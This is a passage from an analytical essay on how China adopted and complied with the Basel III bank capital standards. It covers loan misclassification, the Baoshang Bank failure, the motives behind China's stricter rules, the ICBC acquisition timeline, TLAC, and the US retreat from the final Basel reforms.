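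Suppose a bank has 1 billion yuan of company loans, all with a risk weight of 100%, and 120 million of capital. It reports 1% of the loans as bad, but another 6% have gone unpaid for more than 90 days, and the bank will recover only half of that money. Ignoring tax and existing provisions, it should set aside another 30 million to cover the loss.

| | As reported | With honest classification |
|---|---|---|
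| Bad loans | 10 million (1%) | 70 million (7%) |
| Capital | 120 million | 90 million |
| Risk-weighted assets | 1,000 million | 970 million |
| Capital ratio | 12% | 9.3% |

The bank's reported ratio of 12% is 2.7 percentage points above the correct figure of 9.3%. The reported ratio comfortably exceeds the 10.5% that China requires of an ordinary bank, including the buffer, but at 9.3% the bank would have to restrict its payouts. The gap in the written rules that most worried the 2013 review team amounted to only about 0.15 percentage points. Errors in classifying loans can easily matter more than all the deviations the reviewers measured.

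In 2018, Chinese regulators made banks count loans more than 90 days overdue as bad. The Macau Daily Times reported that the change produced a record rise in bad loans and wiped out the capital of some small lenders. At Anhui Tongcheng Rural Commercial Bank, according to the rating agency CCXI, the share of bad loans rose from 3.03% to 12.25% in a year, and the capital ratio fell from 14.06% to 2.28%. Some of those loans may have gone bad that year, but most of the damage was probably older. The ratios such banks had reported earlier were therefore a poor measure of their health. But the Chinese authorities themselves made the banks reveal these losses, which a government that only wanted to look compliant would be unlikely to do.

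The 90-day rule does not catch every bad loan. A bank can lend a struggling borrower new money to make its payments, so that the old loan never becomes overdue. It can also sell bad loans to one of the country's asset management companies, which specialise in distressed debt. If the company pays more than the loans are worth, the bank avoids reporting the full loss. The IMF found that reported bad loans had stayed below 2% for years, but it called the banks' balance sheets "opaque" and said that such practices might be hiding losses.

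China's representative at the IMF rejected this in a statement published with the assessment. He said that bad loans had stayed low because banks disposed of about 3 trillion yuan of them a year, roughly the same amount as new bad loans, and that open bidding set the prices. But data on what asset management companies pay for the loans, and how much they later recover, are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these sales were real disposals and how many only moved the loss.

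The disagreement is sharpest over local government financing vehicles, companies through which local governments borrow for roads and other public works. Banks hold about three quarters of the vehicles' debt. IMF staff estimated that 39 to 46% of the debt needed restructuring before the vehicles could service it. China's central bank put the share of bad loans in bank lending to the vehicles at 0.21% for national banks and 0.10% for local ones. China's representative also accused the staff of counting some debts twice and put the total at no more than 51 trillion yuan instead of 58 trillion, but the two assessments are far apart even with the lower total.

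Both could be accurate, because they measure different things. The Chinese figures count loans on which payments have stopped. The IMF staff asked whether the vehicles earned enough to cover their interest, without counting support that local governments might give. A loan remains good in the official figures as long as a local government or a new lender keeps up the payments. The banks' capital then depends on how long that support lasts, and the slump in land sales has already weakened local governments' finances.

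### Baoshang Bank

On 24 May 2019 China's central bank and its banking regulator took over Baoshang, the first such intervention in two decades. The bank's earlier figures had given little sign of serious trouble. For June 2015 it reported a capital ratio of 10.82%, above the minimum, and a bad-loan ratio of 1.60%, lower than is normal for a troubled bank. BOFIT (2019), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, noted that Baoshang still reported bad loans below 2% at the end of 2016. Baoshang then stopped publishing annual accounts.

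Baoshang Bank showed warning signs in 2017. Caixin Global's opinion piece *Baoshang Bank Takeover Exposes Funding Conundrum of Small Banks* (2019) reported that the bank's ratio of higher-quality capital had dropped to 7.33% by the middle of that year, below the regulatory minimum, and that its bad-loan ratio exceeded 3.25% at year-end. The real position was far worse. Caixin Global's *China Allows Baoshang Bank to Go Bankrupt in Final Cleanup* (2020) put its bad loans at 290 billion yuan at the end of 2017, when its total assets were 556 billion. Caixin Global's *Five Things to Know About China's First Bank Failure in Decades* (2020) reported that inspectors found the bank 220 billion yuan short of capital after the takeover.

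Most of the money had gone to the bank's owner, a conglomerate called Tomorrow Group. Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who led the takeover team, described the scheme in an article translated in Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*. Between 2005 and 2019 the group took 156 billion yuan out of Baoshang through 347 loans to 209 shell companies, and every loan went bad. The group owned 89% of the bank through 35 shareholders, which held about 2.6% each on average, well below the 5% at which an investor needed the regulator's approval. Managers embezzled a further 50 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global.

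China's limit on large exposures, which received a "compliant" grade in the year of the takeover, is meant to prevent this, but it does little good if supervisors cannot see that 209 borrowers are really a single borrower.

Local supervision failed as well. The banking regulator named Baoshang among the seven least risky city banks in 2006 and 2007, after Tomorrow Group had started draining money from it. Zhou writes that senior officials in the regulator's Inner Mongolia branch took bribes and interfered in the bank's appointments and contracts, and that some of them obtained large loans from it through companies they controlled. Zhou works for the central bank, so he had some reason to stress another agency's failings. But his account embarrasses the Chinese state as a whole, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses.

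Baoshang is good evidence for part of Walter's argument, because a bank evaded the rules and local regulators helped it. It is weaker evidence for Nölke's argument that the authorities themselves are pretending, because the fraud deceived Beijing too, at least until a task force began investigating Tomorrow Group in May 2017. The central authorities look worse over the next two years, when investigators were uncovering the losses but the bank stayed open and creditors kept lending to it without up-to-date accounts. According to Caixin Global, the large creditors eventually recovered 90% of their money and would have recovered less than 60% without public funds.

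### Small banks and large ones

Baoshang was tiny by Chinese standards. China Construction Bank, which managed it after the takeover, had about 40 times its assets. But insiders had also seized control of two other banks, Bank of Jinzhou and Hengfeng Bank, according to Zhou. More recently, *'Might not be the last'* (Emma Ma, 2026) reported that regulators had taken over Zhongbang Bank in Wuhan because of its aggressive expansion and credit risks.

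Rural banks are the weakest group. Their bad loans were 2.8% of lending in June 2026, against 1.52% for commercial banks overall, according to China Money Network's *China’s Banking Sector Overhaul* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the rating agency Fitch. The government has been merging or closing rural banks quickly. China Economic Review's *China closes 670 rural banks in financial sector overhaul* (2026) reported that the number of small and midsize rural lenders fell by 18.6% in 2025. Garcia Herrero's *Less is more* (2026) counted 3,193 banks of all kinds at the end of 2025, down from 4,096 in 2021. Mergers may leave supervisors with fewer weak banks to watch, but the IMF cautioned that combining weak banks may not fix their underlying problems.

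Most of the system's money is in banks that the central bank rates as safe. Xinhua's *China's financial risks generally under control* (2025) reports that the central bank's 2025 ratings put 3,217 of 3,529 banks in the safe range, and that these banks held 98% of the assets. Yicai Global's *China's Banking Sector Shows Resilience Against Deteriorating Asset Quality in PBOC Stress Test* reports the same share from the central bank's stress test a year later. Both are official assessments, and they can hardly be more reliable than the loan data behind them.

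The IMF's own stress test is the best available evidence that the large banks' capital is real. It covered the 55 largest banks, which hold close to 80% of banking assets, and assumed a severe slump in which the economy grew by 8.2 percentage points less over two years than in the main forecast. The banks' common equity fell from 10.7% of risk-weighted assets in 2023 to 8.2% in 2026, still well above China's 5% minimum. Twelve banks fell below the minimum, but none was a big state bank, and bringing them back up to it would have cost only 0.7% of GDP.

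The test is not conclusive because it started from the banks' reported balance sheets. If those understate the losses, every number calculated from them is too high. The staff also noticed that the five largest banks, which now use their own models for credit risk, reported rather low risk-weighted assets for their size, but the staff did not receive enough data to find out why.

The property slump is now testing both groups. Sales collapsed in 2021 and large developers defaulted. International Banker's *China's Property Slump* (2026) describes rising mortgage defaults and heavy strain on banks that lent to developers. China's representative at the IMF gave reasons to expect limited damage. Property accounted for about 20% of bank loans, but around four fifths of that was mortgages, so only about 4% of all bank loans were to developers and other property businesses. Home buyers had also made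 average down payments of around 35%, so prices could fall a long way before a bank lost money on a repossessed flat.

According to the same statement, the authorities had extended until the end of 2026 a policy that lets banks roll over developers' existing loans. This may well help builders finish homes that families have already paid for. It also delays when a bank has to classify the loans as bad, and until then the bank's capital ratio may look better than it is.

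### Who supervises the supervisors?

The IMF assessment covers much of what the peer reviews left out. Its staff visited China four times in 2023 and 2024 and assessed supervision itself. They found progress since 2017, including the adoption of Basel III, tighter rules on classifying assets and more attention to risk. They also found that the regulator had too few staff, gaps in specialist skills and limited independence. Chinese officials still expected it to promote growth as well as keep banks safe, and these aims conflict when keeping banks safe means less lending. The IMF had made the same criticism in 2017 and judged that it was still broadly valid. Of the available evidence, this criticism comes closest to supporting Nölke's claim, because a regulator under pressure to support growth has a motive to overlook bad loans.

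The Chinese authorities replied that financial stability was already the regulator's first duty, that the regulator could act independently, and that the IMF's staff had not allowed for China's stage of development. They also disputed the complaint about data. The IMF had tested 33 banks for its 2017 assessment, and this time China supplied confidential figures on 55 banks for the solvency test and 111 for the liquidity tests. But it did not disclose how much each bank had lent to property developers or local financing vehicles, which the staff considered the most acute risks. The staff also lacked supervisory data on the smallest banks.

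In the IMF's latest report, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), its Executive Directors, who represent the member countries, still described the risks to financial stability as elevated. They again called for timely and transparent recognition of losses.

### Do other members' grades mean any more?

A defender of China's record can fairly answer that all this applies to every member country. A good grade has never guaranteed sound banks in any of them, so it would be unfair to expect that of China's grades. Switzerland's rules for global systemically important banks were rated "compliant" in 2016. Credit Suisse, one of the banks they covered, had reported capital well above the minimum when it needed a state-backed rescue in March 2023.

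China's large banks face other checks. They have sold shares in Hong Kong and publish audited accounts, and foreign investors and the IMF study them closely. These checks have some force, but they can come late. Bank of Jinzhou was also listed in Hong Kong, and its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2019 after questioning what some of the bank's loans had been used for. By then, investors had relied on the bank's accounts for several years. Most small Chinese banks are not listed, and China long resisted foreign inspection of its audit firms.

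So the scope of the reviews is no reason to rate China below other members. But the same grade can be weaker evidence of how banks behave in one country than in another. Where banks publish detailed accounts and supervisors can act freely, compliant rules are a fair sign of compliant banks. In China the link is weaker, particularly for small banks, and it depends on loan data that even the IMF could not fully check.

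The grades do show that China turned the Basel standards into public, binding law, with few gaps that mattered at the time. Chinese supervisors therefore have the legal power to act against a bank that overstates its capital, and outsiders can judge the supervisors' actions against a fixed standard. When the IMF asks China to phase out its exceptions for classifying troubled loans, it is largely asking the regulator to apply its own rules.

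## Why did China adopt the rules, and sometimes stricter ones?

Nobody could have fined China for adopting Basel III late or loosely, but it put the capital rules into law on time and set some requirements above the minimum. The strongest evidence points to domestic reasons. The rules cost the big banks little, and officials who wanted to restrain lending found them useful. Chinese regulators also wanted respect and business abroad, but the evidence for that motive is weaker, and the dates in the best-known example do not fit that explanation.

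Much of the evidence comes from Knaack. He read public reports, the financial press and internal journals from two research bodies, one under the State Council and one under the central bank. Between 2012 and 2015 he also interviewed 12 financial regulators in mainland China, Hong Kong, the United States and the European Union. The journals probably deserve the most weight, because in them Chinese policymakers were writing for each other, not for foreigners. The interviews he quotes date from 2013 and 2014, when the rules were already out and Chinese officials had good reason to praise them. Knaack warns that China's behaviour is "only one data point", too little to prove or disprove a theory. But it does count against the political scientist Daniel Drezner's 2010 prediction that a power of China's size would have little incentive to converge on international standards.

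### The rules cost the big banks little

The adjustment cost of a standard is what a country and its firms must give up or change to meet it. For a bank, a higher capital requirement usually means selling new shares, paying smaller dividends or lending less. Western banks expected this to hurt, and their lobby group, the Institute of International Finance, warned in 2011 that Basel III would take more than three percentage points off global growth. Other researchers thought this was exaggerated, though many agreed that banks would pass some of the cost on to borrowers.

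Chinese banks had already made most of the adjustments. According to Knaack, after the state's rescues and the share sales of 2005 to 2010, the 17 biggest banks raised their higher-quality capital from 6% of risk-weighted assets in 2007 to 9.6% in 2010. By September 2012 China's banks met all of Basel III's capital requirements, while Western banks had pressed their regulators to give them until the end of 2018. Xinhua (2012) reported that the new Capital Rules kept the total ratios the CBRC already enforced. Basel III's narrower definition of capital made those ratios somewhat harder to meet, but the banks still met them.

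The table compares the Chinese requirements with the averages that the Basel Committee published for all commercial banks.

| | Requirement or target | Average, end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital | 11.5% for the biggest banks, 10.5% for others | 13% |
| Common equity | 8.5% for the biggest banks, 7.5% for others | 10% |
| Provisions as a share of all loans | 2.5% by 2016 | 2.82% |
| Provisions as a share of bad loans | 150% | 296% |

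The government also helped the banks build up capital by fixing interest rates on loans and deposits. This guaranteed domestic banks a margin of 2 to 2.5 percentage points after 2009, against about 1.45 in the rest of the world. By 2013 the four largest Chinese banks were earning about a third of the world's banking profits. Banks this profitable can add to their capital every year without raising money from investors. Savers paid for part of this by accepting low interest, and taxpayers had paid for the earlier rescues. The adjustment was therefore expensive for China, but most of the cost came before Basel III, and the banks paid little of it.

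Few people in China had a reason to object to the rules. Domestic banks held almost 98% of the market and the state owned most of the large ones, so the government faced nothing like the lobbying in Washington and Brussels.

The reported figures may make the rules look easier to meet than they were. The last row of the table depends on banks' own count of bad loans, which was 0.95% of lending. If the true figure had been 2%, the same provisions would have covered only 141% of bad loans, and the average bank would have missed the target. *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* (Walter, 2014) lists China among the countries where hidden losses may make strict capital ratios easier to meet.

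Low cost explains why China did not resist Basel III, but not why it went further. Knaack treats low cost only as making stricter rules possible. Going further was fairly common, though. By Walter's count, 53 of 132 countries required more total capital than the Basel minimum in 2010, and poorer countries did so more often than rich ones.

### Officials used the rules to restrain lending

China responded to the global crisis with a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, about $586 billion, most of which reached the economy as bank loans. In 2009 outstanding yuan loans grew by 33%, and credit rose from 197% of GDP to 229%. Much of the money went to infrastructure projects run by local governments, which had a poor record of repaying, even though reformers had spent a decade teaching banks to refuse such loans.

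Drawing on the political scientist Victor Shih, Knaack places Basel III in a long contest between generalists and technocrats within the Chinese leadership. Generalists want fast local growth and easy credit to pay for it. Technocrats, many of them in the financial agencies, care more about inflation and sound banks. The stimulus was a victory for the generalists. The technocrats then tried to regain control, and between 2010 and June 2011 the central bank six times raised the share of deposits that banks must keep with it, to a record 21.5% for the major banks. The internal journals describe rules on bank safety as another way to stabilise the economy.

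Because each new loan needs capital behind it, a capital requirement also limits how fast a bank can grow. A bank with a capital ratio of 13% that raises no new capital can expand its risk-weighted assets by 13% before it hits a minimum of 11.5%, since 13 ÷ 1.13 is 11.5. At the 2009 pace of lending, that would take about five months. The same rule could therefore cost a profitable bank little in ordinary times but stop its growth in a boom, so China could have adopted the rules both because they cost little and because it wanted to restrain credit.

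Some details of China's rules are well suited to restraining lending. China Economic Review's *CBRC unveils higher bank capital requirements* reported that the 2011 draft would let the CBRC raise required ratios by another 2.5 percentage points when it thought credit was growing too fast. Basel III has a similar buffer, but it has no counterpart to China's target for provisions of 2.5% of all loans, good or bad. That target makes every new loan slightly more expensive for the bank.

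The technocrats could have written strict rules without Basel, but domestic rules are easy to relax in the next slump. An international standard with published reviews is more awkward to abandon. Walter, who interviewed Chinese officials and bankers, thinks reformers could justify modestly strict rules as making up for the damage of the credit boom. He notes that Chinese leaders had used Basel ratios as leverage over their own banks since the 1990s, though with little success at first. China wrote the 8% capital minimum into law in 1995, but in 2003 the banks that met it held only 0.6% of the system's assets. By the end of 2008 the figure was 99.9%. Japanese regulators had also used Basel I to overcome domestic opposition.

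The best evidence for this explanation is that China became less strict when its economy slowed. The CBRC first planned to start at the beginning of 2012, a year before anyone else, but dropped the plan. The trade-press report *China abandons early adoption plan for Basel III* attributed the change to fears about growth in the eurozone and at home. The 2011 draft gave the biggest banks until the end of 2013 to comply in full and the others until the end of 2016. According to Walter, the authorities moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Knaack gives the final deadline as the end of 2016, but this seems to come from the abandoned plan, because the Basel Committee confirmed in 2013 that the Capital Rules followed the Committee's timetable. China adopted the leverage ratio and a few other requirements early, but it mostly kept to the Basel schedule.

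Chinese officials changed their minds about being strict between August 2011 and June 2012, as a slowdown made them more worried about growth. Foreign regulators had become no less sceptical in that time, so impressing them was probably not the main reason for the strictness.

The rules were at best half successful at restraining credit, since borrowers and banks turned to shadow banking. The journals show that officials valued capital rules as a tool, but they don't show how the State Council reached its decision, and nobody has published an account of the State Council meeting.

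### The regulator wanted more authority

Among the technocrats, the CBRC had reasons of its own. Xi (2016), in *Why Has Basel III Become Hard Law for China*, traces the country's enthusiasm partly to the regulator's institutional interest. The CBRC had to impose strict capital rules on banks owned by central ministries, local governments and state enterprises, and many of these owners were more powerful than the CBRC.

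In Xi's account, the CBRC solved this problem by pushing in the Basel negotiations for the capital standards it wanted at home. Once the Committee had adopted them, the CBRC could tell the banks and their owners that China had to honour an international commitment. An owner who would have ignored a request from the CBRC would then have to explain why China should break that commitment.

Reviewers from the IMF and the World Bank had already noticed that the CBRC lacked authority. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving Acquisition of Shares of a Bank* (2012) quotes their finding that it needed outside approval for its budget and staff numbers, and that the State Council could override its rules. The Chinese authorities replied that the State Council could do this only if a rule broke the law, and that it had never done so. Even so, an agency in this position has good reason to look for allies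 abroad.

The CBRC's quick corrections during the 2013 peer review also fit Xi's explanation, because a regulator that already wanted stricter rules would have welcomed an excuse to issue them. But a regulator that only wanted a good grade might have acted just as fast.

Xi's explanation accounts for China's adoption of the Basel minimum better than for its stricter rules. No international commitment required the CBRC to go beyond the minimum, so it needed a domestic argument for doing so, such as the credit boom. Xi also describes the CBRC as more active in Basel than Knaack does, but this disagreement matters less than it seems. The CBRC may have argued for strict rules without deciding the outcome, and once China had committed to the rules, the CBRC could cite that commitment regardless of who had written them.

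### Reputation and foreign business

Knaack gives most weight to reputation. A foreign regulator deciding whether to license a Chinese bank has to judge how well China supervises it, and an investor who lends to the bank has to judge whether it is safe. Chinese banks had no long record of sound management, because the state had twice rescued the largest of them. China's own rules reassured few people, because the state both regulated and owned the banks. Basel III was a standard that foreigners already accepted, and foreign reviewers would confirm that China had adopted it. Knaack argues that China exceeded the standard because compliance alone would not have overcome so much distrust.

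Knaack's interviews show that the distrust was real. A US regulator told him that nobody he could think of took Chinese bank data at face value. A Chinese regulator complained that the Americans had long refused to let Chinese banks open branches, on the grounds that "you have a poor regulation". When asked why China was doing so much, the same regulator imagined foreign colleagues saying, "Okay, the Chinese regulators really made a lot of progress." Knaack also cites a 2007 survey in which Chinese bank managers gave reputation as one reason for working towards Basel II.

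India's case offers some support for this explanation. India is the only developing country besides China among the nine jurisdictions that Knaack lists as stricter than Basel III. In 2015 a senior official at its central bank said that Indian banks would be at a disadvantage abroad if India's standards were seen as lower, especially since the Committee publishes its peer reviews.

Foreign business was a small part of Chinese banking, and most of the 511 banks under the Capital Rules had none. China could have applied the rules only to the few that wanted to expand abroad. Applying them to every city and rural bank makes more sense if the aim was to control lending at home.

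### The ICBC case

Knaack's main example is the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the country's largest bank, which wanted to buy the US business of Hong Kong's Bank of East Asia. In his account, the Federal Reserve blocked the purchase in 2011 over concerns about supervision, then changed its mind in the summer of 2012. That was three years after China joined the Committee, and the same summer that the CBRC issued its stricter-than-Basel rules. His account suggests that strict rules helped to open the American market.

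The order of events is different in the documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2011 | The CBRC approves ICBC's plan to buy 80% of the US bank |
| 15 April 2011 | The Federal Reserve's public notice of the application appears |
| 27 April 2011 | The CBRC publishes its plans for new capital standards |
| 1 June 2011 | The CBRC issues its leverage ratio rule, to take effect in January 2012 |
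| August 2011 | The CBRC circulates draft capital rules |
| 9 May 2012 | The Federal Reserve approves the purchase |
| 6 June 2012 | The State Council adopts the Capital Rules |
| 1 January 2013 | The Capital Rules come into force |

The Federal Reserve approved the purchase four weeks before China adopted the Capital Rules and almost eight months before they took effect. In its order, it described the Chinese rules then in force as Basel I with some features of Basel II, and measured ICBC's capital against the Basel I minimum. It did not mention an earlier refusal, so ICBC appears to have waited nearly 13 months for approval rather than being rejected first. ICBC had up to three months to complete the purchase, which may be why Knaack places the decision in the summer.

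The decision depended on how China supervised its banks, not on Basel III. US law required the Federal Reserve to consider whether ICBC's home regulator, the CBRC, supervised the whole group, including its foreign subsidiaries. So the Federal Reserve looked at how the CBRC inspected banks, what it made them report and how it punished violations. It compared these practices with the Basel Core Principles, a separate standard on supervision that the Committee first issued in 1997. It also relied on the review by the IMF and the World Bank, which had rated China satisfactory overall and "materially noncompliant" in two of 30 areas. Germany also had two low marks in its own review, and Britain had three.

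A weaker version of the market-access explanation is still plausible. Clifford Chance's *China's implementing rules on the new regulatory standard for the banking industry* (2011) shows that the CBRC had announced its new standards more than a year before the approval, and its leverage ratio rule was in force by then. The Federal Reserve mentioned, in a few sentences of a long order, that the CBRC required the big banks to hold total capital of 11.5%, that China supported Basel III and its timetable, and that Chinese officials had helped to draft it. These points probably helped ICBC a little, as signs that China's regulator was improving.

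Diplomacy may have mattered as well. The Associated Press (2012) noted that the ICBC decision followed high-level talks between the two governments the week before. On the same day, the Federal Reserve also let Bank of China open a branch in Chicago and Agricultural Bank of China open one in New York. The timing of the three approvals looks like more than chance, although the Federal Reserve did not mention the talks in its order on ICBC.

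The stakes were also fairly small. The US bank had 13 branches and assets of about $780 million, or 0.03% of ICBC's $2.5 trillion. ICBC had won permission for a New York branch in 2008, before China joined the Committee, although under a lower legal standard. By 2012 it already owned banks in nine other countries, including Britain and Canada. It had done all this under China's old capital rules.

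None of this refutes Knaack's claim about motives. Chinese officials may have believed that strict rules would win licences for their banks, even if the Federal Reserve gave the rules little weight. They also had an incentive to keep improving, since the finding on supervision applied only to ICBC and the Federal Reserve had to reconsider it with each new application. But the case does not show that exceeding Basel III got a Chinese bank anything it could not have had otherwise.

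### What did compliance buy China in Basel?

Knaack argues that because the Basel Committee decides by consensus, a member's influence depends on the size of its financial market and on the legitimacy it earns by following the Committee's standards. China's share of international finance was still negligible, so compliance was its only way to gain influence. A Hong Kong regulator told him that China adopted international standards quickly "to be treated more seriously than other developing jurisdictions". The CBRC hinted at a similar motive when it suggested, in its reply to the 2013 review, that the Basel Committee use such dialogues to collect opinions on how to improve the standards.

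Basel III itself shows little sign that compliance gave China influence over the rules. Knaack found none. Xi says that the CBRC pushed hard for the standards it favoured, but other members wanted strict rules too. According to Walter, British regulators would have gone further than the Committee could agree, while the German and French authorities resisted. The British side would have welcomed China's support, but it would be hard to identify any clause that exists because of China.

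Gruin, Knaack and Xu (2018), in *Tailoring for Development*, see China as more active in later years. They argue that China, as a rising power that is still a developing country, pushes for financial rules that leave room for national conditions. They examine bank regulation, the management of cross-border capital flows, and the monitoring of whether countries can afford their debts. Their argument is slightly at odds with China's conduct on Basel III, where it asked for less flexibility than it could have had. It fits better with what happened when a standard would have been expensive for Chinese banks.

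The clearest example is the standard on total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which the Financial Stability Board drew up for the world's most important banks. These banks must have enough capital and long-term debt for their investors, rather than taxpayers, to bear the losses if they fail. The 2014 draft exempted banks from emerging markets "initially". The only three banks that qualified were Chinese. GlobalCapital's *Why carving China's banks out from TLAC is wrong*, an opinion piece, called this extortion and presented the exemption as a condition of China's agreement. It cited nobody who had taken part in the talks, but the exemption could hardly have been meant for any other country.

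The exemption did not last. Open Legal Blog Archive's *FSB TLAC standard for G-SIBs* (2015) sets out the final terms. Most of the banks had to reach 16% of risk-weighted assets by January 2019 and 18% by January 2022. Banks from emerging markets, including China's, had to meet the same percentages but got six more years, until January 2025 and January 2028. They would have to move faster if, within five years, their country's corporate debt market grew to 55% of GDP.

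Cost seems to explain China's six extra years to meet the total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) requirement better than any reward for good behaviour. Chinese banks relied mainly on deposits, which do not count towards the requirement, so they would have had to sell a lot of new debt. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 10 trillion yuan and a capital ratio of 13% would have needed at least another 300 billion yuan to reach 16%, and 500 billion to reach 18%. GlobalCapital's *FSB starts TLAC race for Chinese banks* reported that the big Chinese banks had the furthest to go. China adopted Basel III's capital rules on time, but its banks already met those.

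China's "compliant" grade in 2013 may still have made the others more willing to grant the delay, which came later. But three of the world's most important banks were Chinese, and a standard that left them out entirely would have had an obvious gap, so China might have had the same bargaining power with a mediocre grade.

China has since used the time to comply. *Chinese G-Sibs add 500bn yuan to TLAC headroom* (Mok, 2026) reported that the country's biggest banks had widened their margin above the requirement ahead of 2028. China also made the target easier to reach. According to Wu (2024), citing S&P Global Ratings, it relaxed some of its rules in 2024 to align them with Basel III, which reduced the amount these banks needed. The change lowered the output floor. China therefore gave up some of the strictness that had impressed foreigners in 2013 when it became inconvenient.

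China tried and failed to change how international bodies saw shadow banking. The G20 and the Financial Stability Board treated lending outside the banks as a threat to stability. Chinese policymakers at first accepted this view but later argued that such lending also served businesses that banks neglected. Knaack and Gruin found that the global bodies were reluctant to adjust their view to suit developing countries. Unable to rewrite the international rules, the Chinese authorities then began to describe much of the sector as financial technology and financial inclusion, subjects on which they could expect a warmer reception.

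### Keeping other countries to the bargain

Walter suggests that China also adopted Basel III to encourage the United States and Europe to do the same. The crisis had reached China from those countries, where regulators had let banks take too many risks. A Chinese regulator whom Walter interviewed in November 2011 saw weak regulation in the big developed countries as the main threat to financial stability, both in China and abroad. China had reason to doubt that the Americans and Europeans would adopt Basel III. The United States had put Basel II into effect late and only in part, and many Americans were attacking Basel III in 2010 and 2011. If China had hesitated, American opponents could have used that as an excuse. Walter compares this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, where rich countries had used China's position in that way.

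He considers this motive secondary to the domestic ones and has less evidence for it. It would help explain why China announced its plans so early and so loudly. It would also explain part of the later retreat, because by 2013 the United States seemed likely to adopt Basel III and China no longer had to set an example. But China's growth slowed at about the same time, so the two causes are hard to separate.

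### Which motives depend on outsiders?

Two of the explanations do not depend on anything foreigners could take away. Chinese banks had enough capital regardless of foreign opinion, and the technocrats could use a published standard to restrain lending whether or not other members were friendly. Even countries outside the Committee routinely copy its rules. Xi's explanation depends on slightly more, because the CBRC's appeal to an international commitment works only as long as Chinese leaders care about keeping it.

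Other governments can withhold the remaining benefits of adopting the rules. They can refuse licences to Chinese banks even if China's rules are good. Committee members can stop listening to Chinese officials, or exempt their own banks from standards China hoped they would have to meet. The reputation China gains from a good published grade is harder to take away, but it helps a Chinese bank less if foreign governments distrust the bank for other reasons. If these benefits were China's main reason for adopting the rules, its compliance should weaken as relations worsen. If domestic reasons mattered more, compliance would be more at risk from Chinese leaders who wanted banks to lend faster.

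## Has the arrangement held as relations between members worsened?

China and the United States still work together in the Basel Committee after eight years of tariffs, sanctions and export controls. The Committee plans to publish reviews of both countries' leverage rules in the same batch in 2027. Other parts of the arrangement have held up less well. The United States has not finished adopting the final Basel III reforms, which were due in 2023, and Britain and the European Union put off parts of their own versions while they waited for the United States to act. Russia dropped out of the review programme after it invaded Ukraine.

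### What continued after 2018

The United States put its first large tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018, restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, and labelled China a currency manipulator that August. Three months later the Committee published its reviews of China's rules on stable funding and large exposures, and gave both sets of rules the top grade. The grades show no sign that the trade war affected the reviews.

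Every November the Financial Stability Board names the global systemically important banks. It uses a scoring method that the Basel Committee designed and data that national supervisors, including China's, collect from their banks. According to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), the latest list has 29 banks, five of them Chinese. The Board sorts the banks into five buckets, and a higher bucket means a higher capital surcharge. ICBC is in the third, three other Chinese banks are in the second, and Bank of Communications is in the first.

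ICBC moved from the second bucket to the third in 2025, which raised its surcharge under the Basel standard from 1.5% to 2% of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with risk-weighted assets of 10 trillion yuan, the increase equals 50 billion yuan of common equity. So China still takes part in a system where a formula it agreed with its rivals can raise the capital requirement of its largest bank.

The Committee has also kept making rules, and because it decides by consensus, neither China nor the United States can have blocked them. On 16 October 2026, it announced final amendments against "window dressing", in which a bank shrinks its balance sheet just before the reporting date to get a lower surcharge (Basel Committee, 2026). In March, the Federal Reserve had proposed addressing the same problem by scoring American banks on yearly averages instead of year-end figures.

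The evidence for this continuity is limited. No outside team has published a review of Chinese rules since November 2019, mainly because the Committee spent the next six years reviewing other members against the same two standards. The 2019 reviews also came before the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The leverage review in 2027 will be the first of China under conditions similar to today's.

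### The American retreat from the final reforms

American regulators have tried twice to adopt the reforms the Committee finished in 2017. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr's dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026).

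| Date | Step | Estimated change in common equity requirements |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Regulators propose rules to adopt the reforms | Up 16% for the affected banks |
| September 2024 | Barr, then in charge of supervision, outlines a softer version | Up 9% for the systemically important banks |
| March 2026 | Regulators replace the 2023 plan with three new proposals | Down 4.8% for the largest banks, including changes to stress tests |
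| 1 December 2026 | Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, tells Congress that the rules are nearly finished | No new estimate |

The three estimates differ somewhat in the banks and rules they cover, but the change of direction is clear. Banks campaigned hard against the 2023 plan. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank, counts more than 350 comment letters and credits Bowman's appointment with changing the outcome "almost overnight". The agencies formally rescinded the 2023 plan in March 2026 (Xu, *Regulators' Basel Pitch May Bring Banks Capital Relief*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 for the replacement.

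The regulators had still not issued a final rule when Bowman testified on 1 December. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote by the end of the year, though she gave no specific date (EconoTimes). Even a vote in December would not mean that banks had to comply soon, because the March proposal set no deadline for them (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

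### How far does the American version depart from Basel?

American regulators disagree about how closely the large-bank proposal follows the Basel standards. *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks, calls it "generally consistent" with them. Bowman (2026, in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*) admitted to "modest deviations" at the March vote. Barr counted more than 20 material deviations that weaken the standard.

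The American proposal departs most strikingly from Basel on the capital that banks hold against trading losses. Basel lets a bank calculate this risk with its own model, subject to the output floor. Once the floor is fully phased in, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the regulator's standardised method would produce. If a bank did nothing but trade, and the standardised method required 100 million of capital while the bank's own model required 50 million, the bank would need 72.5 million with the floor but only 50 million under the American proposal. By Barr's account, the proposal also makes the standardised figure a ceiling, so if the model required 130 million, the bank would need only 100 million.

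Two of Barr's other examples are narrower. The proposal would reduce the capital penalty that Basel adds when a bank's model relies on prices for which there is little market data. It would also extend to all securitisations a favourable formula setting that Basel reserves for simple and transparent ones.

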